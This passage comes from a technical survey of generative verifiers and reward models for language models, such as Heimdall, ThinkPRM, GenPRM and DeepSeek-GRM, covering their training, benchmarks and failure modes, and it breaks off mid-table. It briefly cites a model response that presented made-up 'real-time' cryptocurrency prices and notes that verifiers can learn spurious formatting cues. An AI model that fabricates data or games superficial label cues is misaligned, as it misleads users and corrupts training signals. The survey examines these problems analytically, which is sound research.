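Shi and Jin also used Heimdall to look for errors in NuminaMath, an open collection of 860,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Part of the collection is synthetic, meaning a language model wrote both the problems and the solutions. They sampled 8,192 problem-solution pairs from the harder synthetic problems and had Heimdall check each pair eight times. It rejected nearly half of them with high confidence. One rejected pair was a multiple-choice question about a jumping rabbit in which none of the options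 was correct. The solution used a wrong probability in an equation and happened to arrive at one of the options.

The researchers checked ten of the pairs Heimdall had rejected all eight times and agreed with every rejection. Even if only 80% of such rejections were justified, all ten in a sample would be correct about one time in nine. They did not check any accepted pairs, so how many errors Heimdall missed is unknown. NuminaMath's developers had independently found that training on this synthetic data made models slightly worse, which is consistent with a high error rate but does not confirm the figure of one half.

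### Does Heimdall check, or does it solve the problem again?

GenRM seemed to check answers largely by solving the problem again and comparing results, and Heimdall's training allows this too. Heimdall has to judge whether the final answer is correct, and its reward depends only on that judgment. Shi and Jin acknowledge that some write-ups give the answer with only a sentence of explanation. A verifier then has little choice but to solve the problem itself.

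A verifier can be highly accurate even if it only solves each problem itself and compares answers. Suppose such a verifier solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the solver it checks has the same success rates, and their wrong answers rarely coincide. On the easier half, 90% of the solutions are correct and the verifier rejects a tenth of those, so 9% of its verdicts are wrong. On the harder half, 10% of the solutions are correct and it rejects nine tenths of those, so 9% of its verdicts are again wrong. Its accuracy is therefore 91%, or 95% with a majority vote over many checks, although it solves only half of the problems on average.

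Such a verifier would not help with selection, however. It would accept each answer about as often as it produced that answer itself, so the answer it accepted most often would be the majority answer. Heimdall reached 83.3%, compared with 70% for majority voting, so either it does more than solve and compare, or training made it a better solver than the model it was checking. Shi and Jin do not report how well Heimdall solves the problems, which would help distinguish these explanations.

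Training made some kind of difference. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models without special training gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Heimdall, which was trained from a copy of the solver, improved on the solver's majority vote.

In the published examples, Heimdall really checks the solutions. One example is the AIME problem that the solver got right once in 256 attempts, about a sequence in which each term is calculated from the one before. Heimdall went through the solution's algebra line by line, then tested the formula with numbers. It is unlikely to have found the answer by solving the problem in the ordinary way, unless it had become much better at such problems than the solver.

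The proof results support the same conclusion, because a proof problem states what must be shown and leaves no final answer to compare. Heimdall still did some solving when it checked proofs. It rejected a proof about players voting for a team captain because one step was wrong, but it also sketched its own argument and noted that the proof lacked it. The three spatial reasoning problems it missed also suggest that Heimdall has trouble checking solutions to problems it cannot solve.

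Studies of other verifiers found that they often re-solve the problem. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 39.1% of GPT-4o's rejections of correct answers to hard problems contained a mistake in its own attempt at a solution. GPT-4.1-mini classified the rejections and was instructed to count even an implicit claim about the right answer as an attempt, so the figure may overstate full re-solving.

They also found verifiers that did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, some with only three options. Suppose a verifier re-solves a three-option question, always picks a wrong option, and accepts only answers that match its own. It never accepts the correct answer and rejects a given wrong one half of the time, so its TPR and TNR average 25%, while random verdicts would average 50%. Re-solving explains the below-chance results, though persuasive wrong answers could also contribute.

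Chen, Wei and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. If a verifier finds the right answer with probability c, accepts only answers that match its own, and spreads its mistakes evenly over k possible answers, then a correct answer outscores a wrong one with probability

½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

They treat this as an upper limit, since a verifier that shares the solver's mistakes will do worse. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option research mathematics questions, which gives a limit of 54.2%. The measured figure was 48.9%, no better than chance. On factual questions the limit was 78.3% and the measured figure 73.5%. One of their five comparisons exceeded the limit, but that comparison could not rule out the effect of question difficulty. The formula does not cover tasks where a quick local check is enough, such as testing one step of a proof, so it cannot show that verifiers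 of long solutions always re-solve the problem.

Models can also misjudge answers to problems they are able to solve. In *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models asked to pick the better of two responses chose wrongly on 15–35% of such problems. Given the correct answer, they judged about 95% of pairs correctly. The models apparently solved problems less well while judging than when asked only for a solution. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a model to solve each problem before judging, with half of the reward for its own solution and half for the verdict. For that model, this reduced the rate of wrong choices on solvable problems by 16.2%, compared with a 6.9% reduction when only the verdict earned a reward.

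*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics with steps graded by people, offers some evidence that checking is easier than solving. Three models checked their own solutions, and each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model could match the share it had written correctly just by accepting every step, so the result only shows that each model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

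A more direct test would be to give Heimdall the same final answers with and without the solver's reasoning. If its accuracy hardly changed, it would be making little use of that reasoning. One could also instruct the verifier to inspect the given steps and not write a full solution, as a prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) does. A reasoning model might still solve the problem in its chain of thought, so one would have to read that as well.

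## ThinkPRM: finding the wrong step with long reasoning

Heimdall's training rewarded only the verdict, so the model received the same reward for rejecting a wrong solution whether or not its reason was correct. To repair a solution or decide whether to trust the critic, people need to know where the solution fails. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, two verifiers from 2025, write out a check of every step.

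### One solution with an early error

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small chat model's solution begins as follows, with the steps numbered from 0:

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and gets 208°.
- Step 2 uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to replace 208° with −28°.
- Step 3 uses the rule cos(−θ) = cos θ to replace −28° with 28°.

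The rule in step 2 is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. The correct answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).

A verifier that solves the problem again and gets 152 can reject this solution without locating the error. A verifier that miscalculates 568 − 360 and marks step 1 as wrong will reject it too. Both get full marks if only the verdict counts. Locating the first error in step 2 also helps fix the solution, because the solver can keep steps 0 and 1 and continue from 208°.

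QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error. It accepted steps 0 and 1, then tested the rule in step 2 with θ = 30°. The cosine of 150° is −√3/2 and that of 30° is √3/2, so the rule fails. The model identified step 2 as wrong without working out the answer to the problem, so at least in this case, checking was easier than solving.

A verifier can name the right step and still give a wrong explanation. It might pick step 2 on the mistaken grounds that 180 − 208 is not −28, or, with only a few steps to choose from, by luck. Naming the right step is better evidence of a sound critique than a correct verdict is, but a person or a second model still has to check the objection (see "DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and the checker's own objections").

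### What ProcessBench measures

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Of these, 400 are to problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether later steps are wrong. Step 3 above, for example, applies a valid rule to a wrong value. *Hard2Verify* is stricter and counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, as a competition judge might.

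People with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled the solutions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. The remaining solutions are probably the clearer cases, so models may do worse on ordinary ones. People, too, find it hard to check a solution to a problem they cannot solve. The annotators became hesitant in such cases, and Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions to help.

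Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Verifiers such as GenRM and Heimdall were trained on labels based on the final answer. On problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH, about half the solutions labeled correct this way would contain an error. These solutions came from 2024 models, though, and stronger models may reach right answers by bad reasoning less often.

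The benchmark's score, F1, combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A verifier that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. With a = 45% and b = 95%, the ordinary average is 70% but F1 is 61%. The first accuracy, a, is at most the true negative rate, because rejecting a flawed solution counts as correct only if the verifier also locates the error.

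### Reasoning models, chat models and step scorers

Zheng and colleagues compared general models with process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to rate each step. The table shows some of their results. F1 is the average over the four sets of problems, and the last two columns cover only OlympiadBench.

| Model | Kind | F1 | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
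| o1-mini | Reasoning model | 87.9 | 80.2% | 95.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning model | 71.5 | 61.4% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | Chat model | 61.9 | 45.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Chat model | 61.2 | 38.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Step scorer, human labels | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Step scorer, automatic labels | 31.5 | 15.0% | 71.1% |

The two reasoning models located far more errors than the others. The step scorers look weak here partly because they are small. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model of about the same size, scored 32.6, well below the scorer trained on human labels.

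QwQ-32B-Preview's lead over the chat models depended on repeated checks. Its score of 71.5, like the scores of the other open general models, comes from a majority vote over eight checks. With a single check, in which the model always picked the most likely token, its four scores average 49.1, compared with 58.5 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its lead over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, shrank from 22 points to 4. Always picking the most likely token may work badly for reasoning models, but long reasoning evidently did not make a single check reliable. OpenAI's o1-mini, however, reached 87.9 with one check per solution.

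More recent scores are harder to find for the strongest models than for specialised verifiers. The full release of QwQ-32B scored 83.7, and the step scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report 75.8 for their 14B verifier and still list o1-mini's 87.9 as the highest score. Their comparison includes no frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so the current best score may be higher.

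Newer benchmarks use harder material. *Hard2Verify* contains frontier models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-5.2, can find the first mistake in the work of AI agents that use tools. Such mistakes seem hard to locate. In a similar test, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt identified the earliest wrong step in 28% of agents' failed attempts, while their own 14B verifier identified it in 54%.

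Zhang, Jiao and colleagues also measured how often a verifier detects an error but flags the wrong step. Given only the solution up to the step in question, their verifier located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged another step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. So when it flagged a step, it was the wrong one about 43% of the time. Including the later steps reduced wrong locations to 15.7%. They attribute this largely to steps that look like mistakes but prove useful later in the solution.

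### Training ThinkPRM on a thousand checks

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, wanted a step-by-step verifier that needs few human labels. They reasoned that a reasoning model already knows how to work through a solution and mostly has to learn to do so in an orderly way. Their recipe is short:

1. They took solutions from PRM800K, a public collection in which people have labelled each step of model-written solutions to MATH problems.
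2. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of these solutions, marking each step as correct or incorrect and stopping at the first incorrect one.
3. They kept a check only if every mark agreed with the human label and the check was at most 4,096 tokens long. They stopped when they had 1,000 checks, about half of them of flawed solutions.
4. They fine-tuned reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these checks. The 14B model took an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

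The 1,000 checks cover about 8,000 step labels. For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained step scorers on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K, roughly 90 times as many.

The filter is much stricter than GenRM's for flawed solutions, since GenRM's used only the verdict. In a solution with nine steps, a guess at the first wrong step is right only about one time in nine. The filter is weak for correct solutions, because a careless check that marks every step as correct passes it. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some bad checks may remain.

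They tested the stricter filter by training a 1.5B verifier on each of two larger sets. One had 65,000 checks that agreed with the step labels, and the other had 128,000 that only had to reach the right verdict. The verifier trained on the second set was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions, despite having almost twice as much data. This is good evidence that filtering only by verdict lets in checks that make the verifier worse.

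### How well ThinkPRM checks

Much like GenRM, ThinkPRM writes a check of a solution and then uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench for the same models before and after training. An output is invalid if no verdict can be extracted from it.

| Base model | F1 as a prompted judge | Invalid outputs | F1 as ThinkPRM | Invalid outputs |
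|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

These figures are probably not comparable with the F1 scores of Zheng and colleagues, because ThinkPRM's figures seem to measure only whether the yes-or-no verdict is right. Khalifa and colleagues put random guessing at 39.1 on this set, which is plausible for a yes-or-no question but far too high for naming one of about nine steps. So ThinkPRM's checks do point to a first wrong step, but the published scores don't show how often they point to the right one.

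ThinkPRM's verdicts are still impressive, beating those of step scorers trained on about 100 times as much data by up to 8 points. Part of its improvement over the prompted judge came from finishing the check at all, and part depends on the prompt. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14B model to find the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 72.8 to 77.7, reducing ThinkPRM's lead from 14.5 points to 9.6. The same change raised F1 on Omni-MATH from 67.8 to 76.6. Apparently, having to locate the error also helps a model judge whether the solution is correct.

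In best-of-N on 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM-14B was at least as accurate as the step scorer at every number of samples, and it had the best results on AIME 2024. Khalifa and colleagues also used verifiers to guide a search. The generator extends each of several unfinished solutions with four possible next steps, the verifier scores the results, and only the best are kept for the next round, so the search depends on detecting errors soon after they occur. With a 1.5B verifier, ThinkPRM's accuracy on MATH was about 5 points higher than the step scorer's. Averaging four checks instead of using one added more than 5 points. Each of these differences is about five problems out of 100.

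ThinkPRM also transferred better than the step scorer to subjects outside its training. It beat the scorer by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA Diamond, where the scorer's accuracy fell sharply at 32 samples, and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems. Mahan and colleagues had found a similar weakness in scorers. More training on mathematics made ThinkPRM better at mathematics but somewhat worse on the other subjects.

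One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of longer reasoning, which Heimdall's results could not do. Khalifa and colleagues had already trained verifiers reconsider their checks of 200 Omni-MATH solutions up to three times, by adding phrases such as "Let me double check". The extra reasoning helped ThinkPRM, which had been trained to check solutions, but the prompted judge, which had not, got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM did 7.2% better than the judge with the same number of tokens. Reconsidering a check was no better than writing several separate checks with the same total length, and perhaps slightly worse.

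The comparisons with step scorers and majority voting leave out the compute ThinkPRM uses for its checks, so Singhi and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

### GenPRM: running code to check a step

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added code execution in *GenPRM*. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests the step. The model reads the program's output before answering "Yes" or "No". For step 2 of the cosine example, a program could compare cos 208° with cos(−28°) and print two numbers with opposite signs.

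Zhao, Liu and colleagues labelled steps without human annotators by having a model finish each partial solution 32 to 128 times and counting how often it reached the right answer. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. For example, a step that lowers the rate from 50% to 45% passes, but one that lowers it from 50% to 30% fails. A simpler rule, which accepts a step if any attempt succeeds afterwards, gave a worse verifier (an F1 of 73.2 instead of 75.2), presumably because a model can sometimes recover from a mistake.

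They then compared these labels with a language model's judgments and discarded every solution where the two disagreed about any step. This removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples. Filtering like this seems necessary, because *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a step scorer trained on automatically generated labels.

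| Verifier | F1 with one check | F1 with eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step scorer) | 78.3 | – |

These scores do require the verifier to locate the wrong step. With eight checks, the 7B GenPRM outperforms a scorer ten times its size, but it doesn't necessarily use less compute. Eight checks by a 7B model take 56 units of compute per token of a single check, while one reading by a 72B scorer takes 72 units per token of the solution. GenPRM therefore uses more compute once each check is more than about 1.3 times as long as the solution. On a set of competition problems, Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that majority voting worked better with a small token budget and GenPRM with a large one.

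Most of GenPRM's advantage comes from written reasoning. A 7B verifier trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" directly scored 60.0. GenPRM scored 79.3 with eight checks when it wrote only the analysis, and 80.5 when it also wrote and ran code. The code added little on ProcessBench, though it may matter more on problems with heavier calculation. GenPRM scored below QwQ-32B, the reasoning model that wrote its training examples, which reached 83.7 with only a prompt.

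Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave the solver GenPRM's comments on the steps GenPRM had rejected, and the solver used them to revise its solution. This improved the solver's accuracy more than criticising its own work did, and accuracy kept rising over several rounds.

### Overlong checks, missing verdicts and invented errors

Longer reasoning gives a verifier more chances to go wrong. When Khalifa and colleagues used the 14B model as a prompted judge, its accurate checks were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens. The inaccurate ones varied in length, with a sharp peak at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens, close to the limit. Some of these repeated themselves endlessly, and others kept trying different ways to solve the problem. The length may not have caused the mistakes, since hard problems lead to both long checks and wrong verdicts, and a check that hits the limit has no verdict. After training, most checks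 were between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

Training nearly eliminated invalid outputs for the three smaller models, but QwQ-32B-Preview's rate of invalid outputs on OlympiadBench rose from 7.9% to 15.1%. Khalifa and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in that model and suspect that full training would solve the problem.

Verifiers can also report errors that don't exist. A rough measure of this is how often they reject fully correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview rejected 45.4% of correct solutions even with a vote over eight checks, although some of those may be cases without a valid verdict. On GSM8K, which has easier problems, it rejected 4.7%. The stronger o1-mini rejected 4.4% on OlympiadBench and 2.1% on GSM8K, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily produce many false alarms.

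A model's verdict can also contradict its critique. In one published check, the untrained 14B model wrote that several steps of a geometry solution lacked justification, then accepted the solution "with some reservations" when it should have rejected it. ThinkPRM has a related weakness. After marking one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps incorrect too.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, suspect that a verifier often leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before writing anything about it. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. It had restated the calculation without redoing it. In another, it rejected a correct area calculation because it was supposedly unclear which side of the rectangle was the length.

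To test their suspicion, they looked at the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before it discusses a step. They averaged the states that came before correct rejections, subtracted the average of those that came before false acceptances, and added the difference to the model's state while it checked new solutions. This made the verifier stricter, so it found more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions. The model therefore already leans toward a verdict before the paragraph begins, and the text that follows may partly rationalise it. But the written reasoning also matters, since in the algebra example the stricter verifier actually did the calculation and got x + 59.

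Zhou, Zhou and colleagues then adjusted the strictness for each solution according to how likely it seemed to be correct. With this method, a 1.7B model's F1 on ProcessBench was 3.7 points higher than with a majority vote over repeated checks, using a quarter of the compute.

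## DeepSeek-GRM: critiques as rewards where no answer key exists

Verifiers such as Heimdall and ThinkPRM check solutions to problems that have a correct answer. Many requests, such as those for advice or help with revision, have no single correct response, so a verifier has to judge how good a response is. Developers need these judgments both to select among responses and to reward each response during reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter generative verifier for general requests. It writes a critique of each response and a score that can serve as the reward.

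### Principles, critiques and scores

DeepSeek-GRM reads a request with one or more responses and writes three things in a single output:

1. principles, which are criteria that suit this particular request, usually with weights;
2. a critique of each response against those principles;
3. a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response.

In one published example, a student asks for an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with analogies or metaphors. DeepSeek-GRM weighted the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the subject at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. These weights only guide the critique. The model writes the overall scores, and no program calculates them from the weights. It scored the two responses 8 and 9 because the second had more creative metaphors, and this ranking matches the recorded preference. A trained scorer gave them 0.47 and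 0.32, wrongly ranking the first higher.

Principles help only if they are good. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the better response 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with its own. Keeping only the principles that had led to right choices raised this to 77.8%, but that selection uses the test's answers. DeepSeek-GRM's principles, apparently without any such selection, raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 78.1%, or about nine more pairs out of 456 than without principles. DeepSeek-GRM itself depends more on principles. Its average over several benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them.

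### Labels and the two stages of training

DeepSeek-GRM needs no answer key when it judges responses, but its training needs labels that identify the best response to each request. Liu and colleagues took these labels from internal data and from open collections of preferences, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They also used the training problems from MATH, where a program can compare each answer with the key. Removing the MATH data lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 86.0% to 83.0%. Surprisingly, accuracy fell much more on the harder chat questions (7.9 points) than on the reasoning questions (1.3 points).

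The first training stage is fine-tuning on filtered examples. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model, wrote principles, critiques and scores three times for each request. Liu and colleagues discarded outputs that gave the top score to the wrong response. They also dropped requests where all three outputs were right, because these were too easy. For some extra examples, they told the model which response was best and kept the output if its scores agreed. These hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, which fits Mahan and colleagues' poor results with revealed preferences. Leaving out the hinted examples lowered scores by 0.8 points on average, and leaving out the unhinted ones lowered them by 1.4.

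The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. The model writes its principles, critiques and scores, and a simple rule sets the reward:

- With several responses, the reward is 1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise. A tie therefore counts as a failure.
- With a single response, the reward is 1 if the model's score matches a label of 0 (wrong) or 1 (correct), and −1 otherwise. Only questions with checkable answers appear in this form.

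A further penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. When this penalty was too small, the model's accuracy collapsed on some kinds of question, such as ordinary chat.

Reinforcement learning raised the average from 68.8 to 69.9. A model not trained on the filtered critiques gained more, from 66.1 to 68.7, so the two training stages partly substitute for each other. During reinforcement learning, critiques of reasoning questions lengthened the most, those of chat questions hardly changed, and those of safety questions became slightly shorter.

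### Summing scores and filtering critiques

To use more verification compute, Liu and colleagues sample k outputs for the same request and add up the scores:

total for response i = s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, k),

where s(i, j) is the score that output j gives to response i. With 32 outputs, totals range from 32 to 320. The researchers shuffle the responses before each output, so that a tendency to favour the first response has less effect.

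Summing scores across critiques allows finer distinctions than any single score. Suppose response A gets an 8 from 60% of critiques and a 7 from the rest, while the slightly better response B gets an 8 from 90% and a 7 from the rest. A single critique gives them the same score 58% of the time and ranks B higher 36% of the time, so breaking ties at random selects B 65% of the time. With 32 independent critiques, the expected totals are about 243 for A and 253 for B, and B has the higher total more than 99% of the time. Like averaging GenRM's repeated verdicts, summing removes only random error.

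Some critiques are simply bad, so Liu and colleagues trained a second model to filter them. This meta reward model is a scorer that reads the request, the responses and one critique, and estimates whether the critique's scores put the best response first. The researchers normally keep the better half of the critiques and sum their scores. In a published example, DeepSeek-GRM judged two short programs, one of which added an unwanted term:

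| Critique | Score for the faulty program | Score for the correct program | Filter's rating of the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | – |

The first critique wrongly claimed that both programs contained a mistake, and the filter rated it far below the others. But the filter learned only from whether a critique's ranking matched the label. Checking whether a critique's objections are true requires a different kind of training (see "DeepSeekMath-V2: checking proofs and the checker's own objections").

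### What the extra critiques gained

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on RewardBench and two newer benchmarks. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has one part with human preferences and another with pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives accuracy in percent. The scorer in the last row is the same size as DeepSeek-GRM and was trained on largely the same preference data.

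| Method | RewardBench | PPE preferences | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique, sampled at random | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| One critique, most likely tokens | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| 32 critiques, summed | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 32 critiques, best 16 summed | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Trained scorer | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

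Summing the scores from 32 critiques gained 3.1 points over one randomly sampled critique, but only 1.1 over one critique generated by always choosing the most likely token. About two thirds of the gain thus made up for accuracy lost to random sampling. Filtering added another 1.8 points. Eight critiques gave most of the benefit, with averages of 70.6 unfiltered and 72.0 filtered. Eight critiques improved a verifier of the kind Ankner and colleagues designed by only 0.3 points, and its scores hardly changed from one critique to the next.

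The filter may work partly by judging the responses itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only the top-rated critique out of 32, accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs rose from 60.4% to 65.2%, but accuracy on RMB fell from 69.7% to 65.2%. Both changes brought accuracy closer to the trained scorer's. The filter is also a scorer and sees the responses, so it could favour critiques that agree with its own ranking.

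Liu and colleagues also compared extra critiques with a larger model. A version with 671 billion parameters scored 88.4% on RewardBench with one critique, while the 27B model scored 88.5% with 32 summed critiques and 89.8% with eight filtered ones. They present this as evidence that extra critiques can help more than extra parameters, but the comparison favours the small model because they trained the large one on only 50,000 filtered examples and without reinforcement learning. They also compared the two only on RewardBench.

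The small model mainly saves memory, not computation. The large model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If all critiques are equally long, 32 critiques by the 27B model take about 23 times as much compute as one by the large model.

### What reinforcement learning adds to prompting

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that compares two responses. It first classifies the request as a reasoning task or a chat task. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the responses with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a weighted list of criteria, much as DeepSeek-GRM does.

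The starting model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 85.8% on RewardBench with only a prompt. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points on reasoning and 7.2 on the harder chat questions, but fell by 3.3 on ordinary chat. Better prompts brought the average to 90.8%. The full method, which first trained the model on about 8,700 explanations written by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude, reached 91.4%.

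Much of this improvement may come from learning which responses the labels favour. The same model reached 90.9% on RewardBench after training to name the better response without any reasoning, only 0.5 points below the full method. The full method's advantage was larger on RMB (7.1 points) and on RM-Bench (3.7 points), which tests whether a verifier notices subtle errors and ignores style. Mahan and colleagues had also found that written reasoning helped more on data unlike the training set.

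In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on both checkable and open-ended requests. The judges learned to state criteria, write their own reference answers and re-examine the responses. On PPE pairs from mathematics, science and general knowledge, the 70B version of J1 was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. The effect of training is smaller than this difference, since J1's figure comes from 32 samples per pair.

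### Long reasoning helps most on reasoning tasks

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a fairly direct test of long reasoning. Its verifier, RRM, starts from a reasoning model and writes a long chain of thought before it picks the better of two responses. As with Heimdall, the training rewards only the verdict. The researchers also trained the same starting models on the same data to give a verdict directly. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

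| Type of question | 7B, direct verdict | 7B, with reasoning | 32B, direct verdict | 32B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Harder chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |

Reasoning before the verdict added 7 to 11 points on reasoning questions. On other types of questions, the effect ranged from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2. Reasoning first also raised agreement with human preferences by 2 to 3 points on PandaLM, a separate test that covers qualities such as clarity and formality.

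DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, shows a similar contrast. Liu and colleagues tested it on 300 RewardBench questions, using only a prompt. It answered 95.6% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for DeepSeek-GRM on the full set, but only 73.3% of the safety questions, compared with 88.0%. It also wrote far more tokens.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained RM-R1 from both an ordinary model and a reasoning model of the same size. At 32B, the version built on the reasoning model scored higher on RM-Bench's mathematics (91.8% against 80.2%) and code (74.1% against 66.8%). It scored slightly lower on chat (74.2% against 75.3%) and on RMB (69.8% against 73.0%).

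Both papers also report that accuracy rises when the verifier is allowed to write more tokens, but these results are averaged over all question types, so the improvement could come mostly from reasoning tasks. Long reasoning can help on preference tasks too, as RM-R1's 7.1-point advantage on RMB shows. The benefit there is less consistent, perhaps because longer analysis can't settle questions of taste.

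### Agreement with labels is weak evidence of correctness

A verifier that agrees with preference labels may still be bad at recognising correct answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a trained scorer, picked the better response in 98.1% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, almost the same as the 32B RRM's 98.3%. But when each chose from the same 32 answers to MATH problems, the scorer chose correctly 56.3% of the time and RRM 89.8%.

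Not all scorers have this weakness. The one Liu and colleagues trained was right on 73.2% of PPE's MATH pairs, compared with 68.8% for DeepSeek-GRM. Their training data included MATH problems, which may be why it did well.

DeepSeek-GRM was right on 86.0% of RewardBench but on only 59.8% of PPE's correctness pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the programming pairs it was right 50.1% of the time. Summing the scores from 32 critiques raised accuracy on the correctness pairs only to 60.4%. When the researchers showed the model the correct answer, accuracy rose to 91.6%. So it can compare a response with a known answer but often cannot work out the answer itself, a limitation it shares with math verifiers.

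Sometimes the label itself is questionable. In one example, a user complains that a list of cryptocurrency prices is out of date. One response admits that it has no access to live data and explains where to find the prices. The other presents "updated real-time prices", which it had probably made up. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the honest response, 7 to 5, but the label favours the other one, so the paper lists this as a failure. Training a model to agree with such labels would teach it to reward made-up information.

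Labels can also be easy to predict for irrelevant reasons. Chen, Li and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork preference collection, a particular formatting marker appeared in every rejected response and no accepted one. A verifier could learn to look for the marker and ignore the content. The researchers removed these pairs from their training data. DeepSeek-GRM and RRM also trained on data from this collection.

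As with GenRM, a correct choice can come with a false critique. In an example about sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and picked the response labelled as better. One of its reasons was that vision loss is not typical of the disease, although retinal damage is a well-known complication.

### From pairs to selection and training

Of these projects, *Reward Reasoning Model* has the best evidence that a verifier's judgments are useful in practice. To choose among many answers, RRM holds a knockout tournament. It compares answers in pairs, the winners advance, and n answers require n − 1 comparisons. With eight answers to each MATH problem from a 7B model, the results were:

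| Method | Accuracy |
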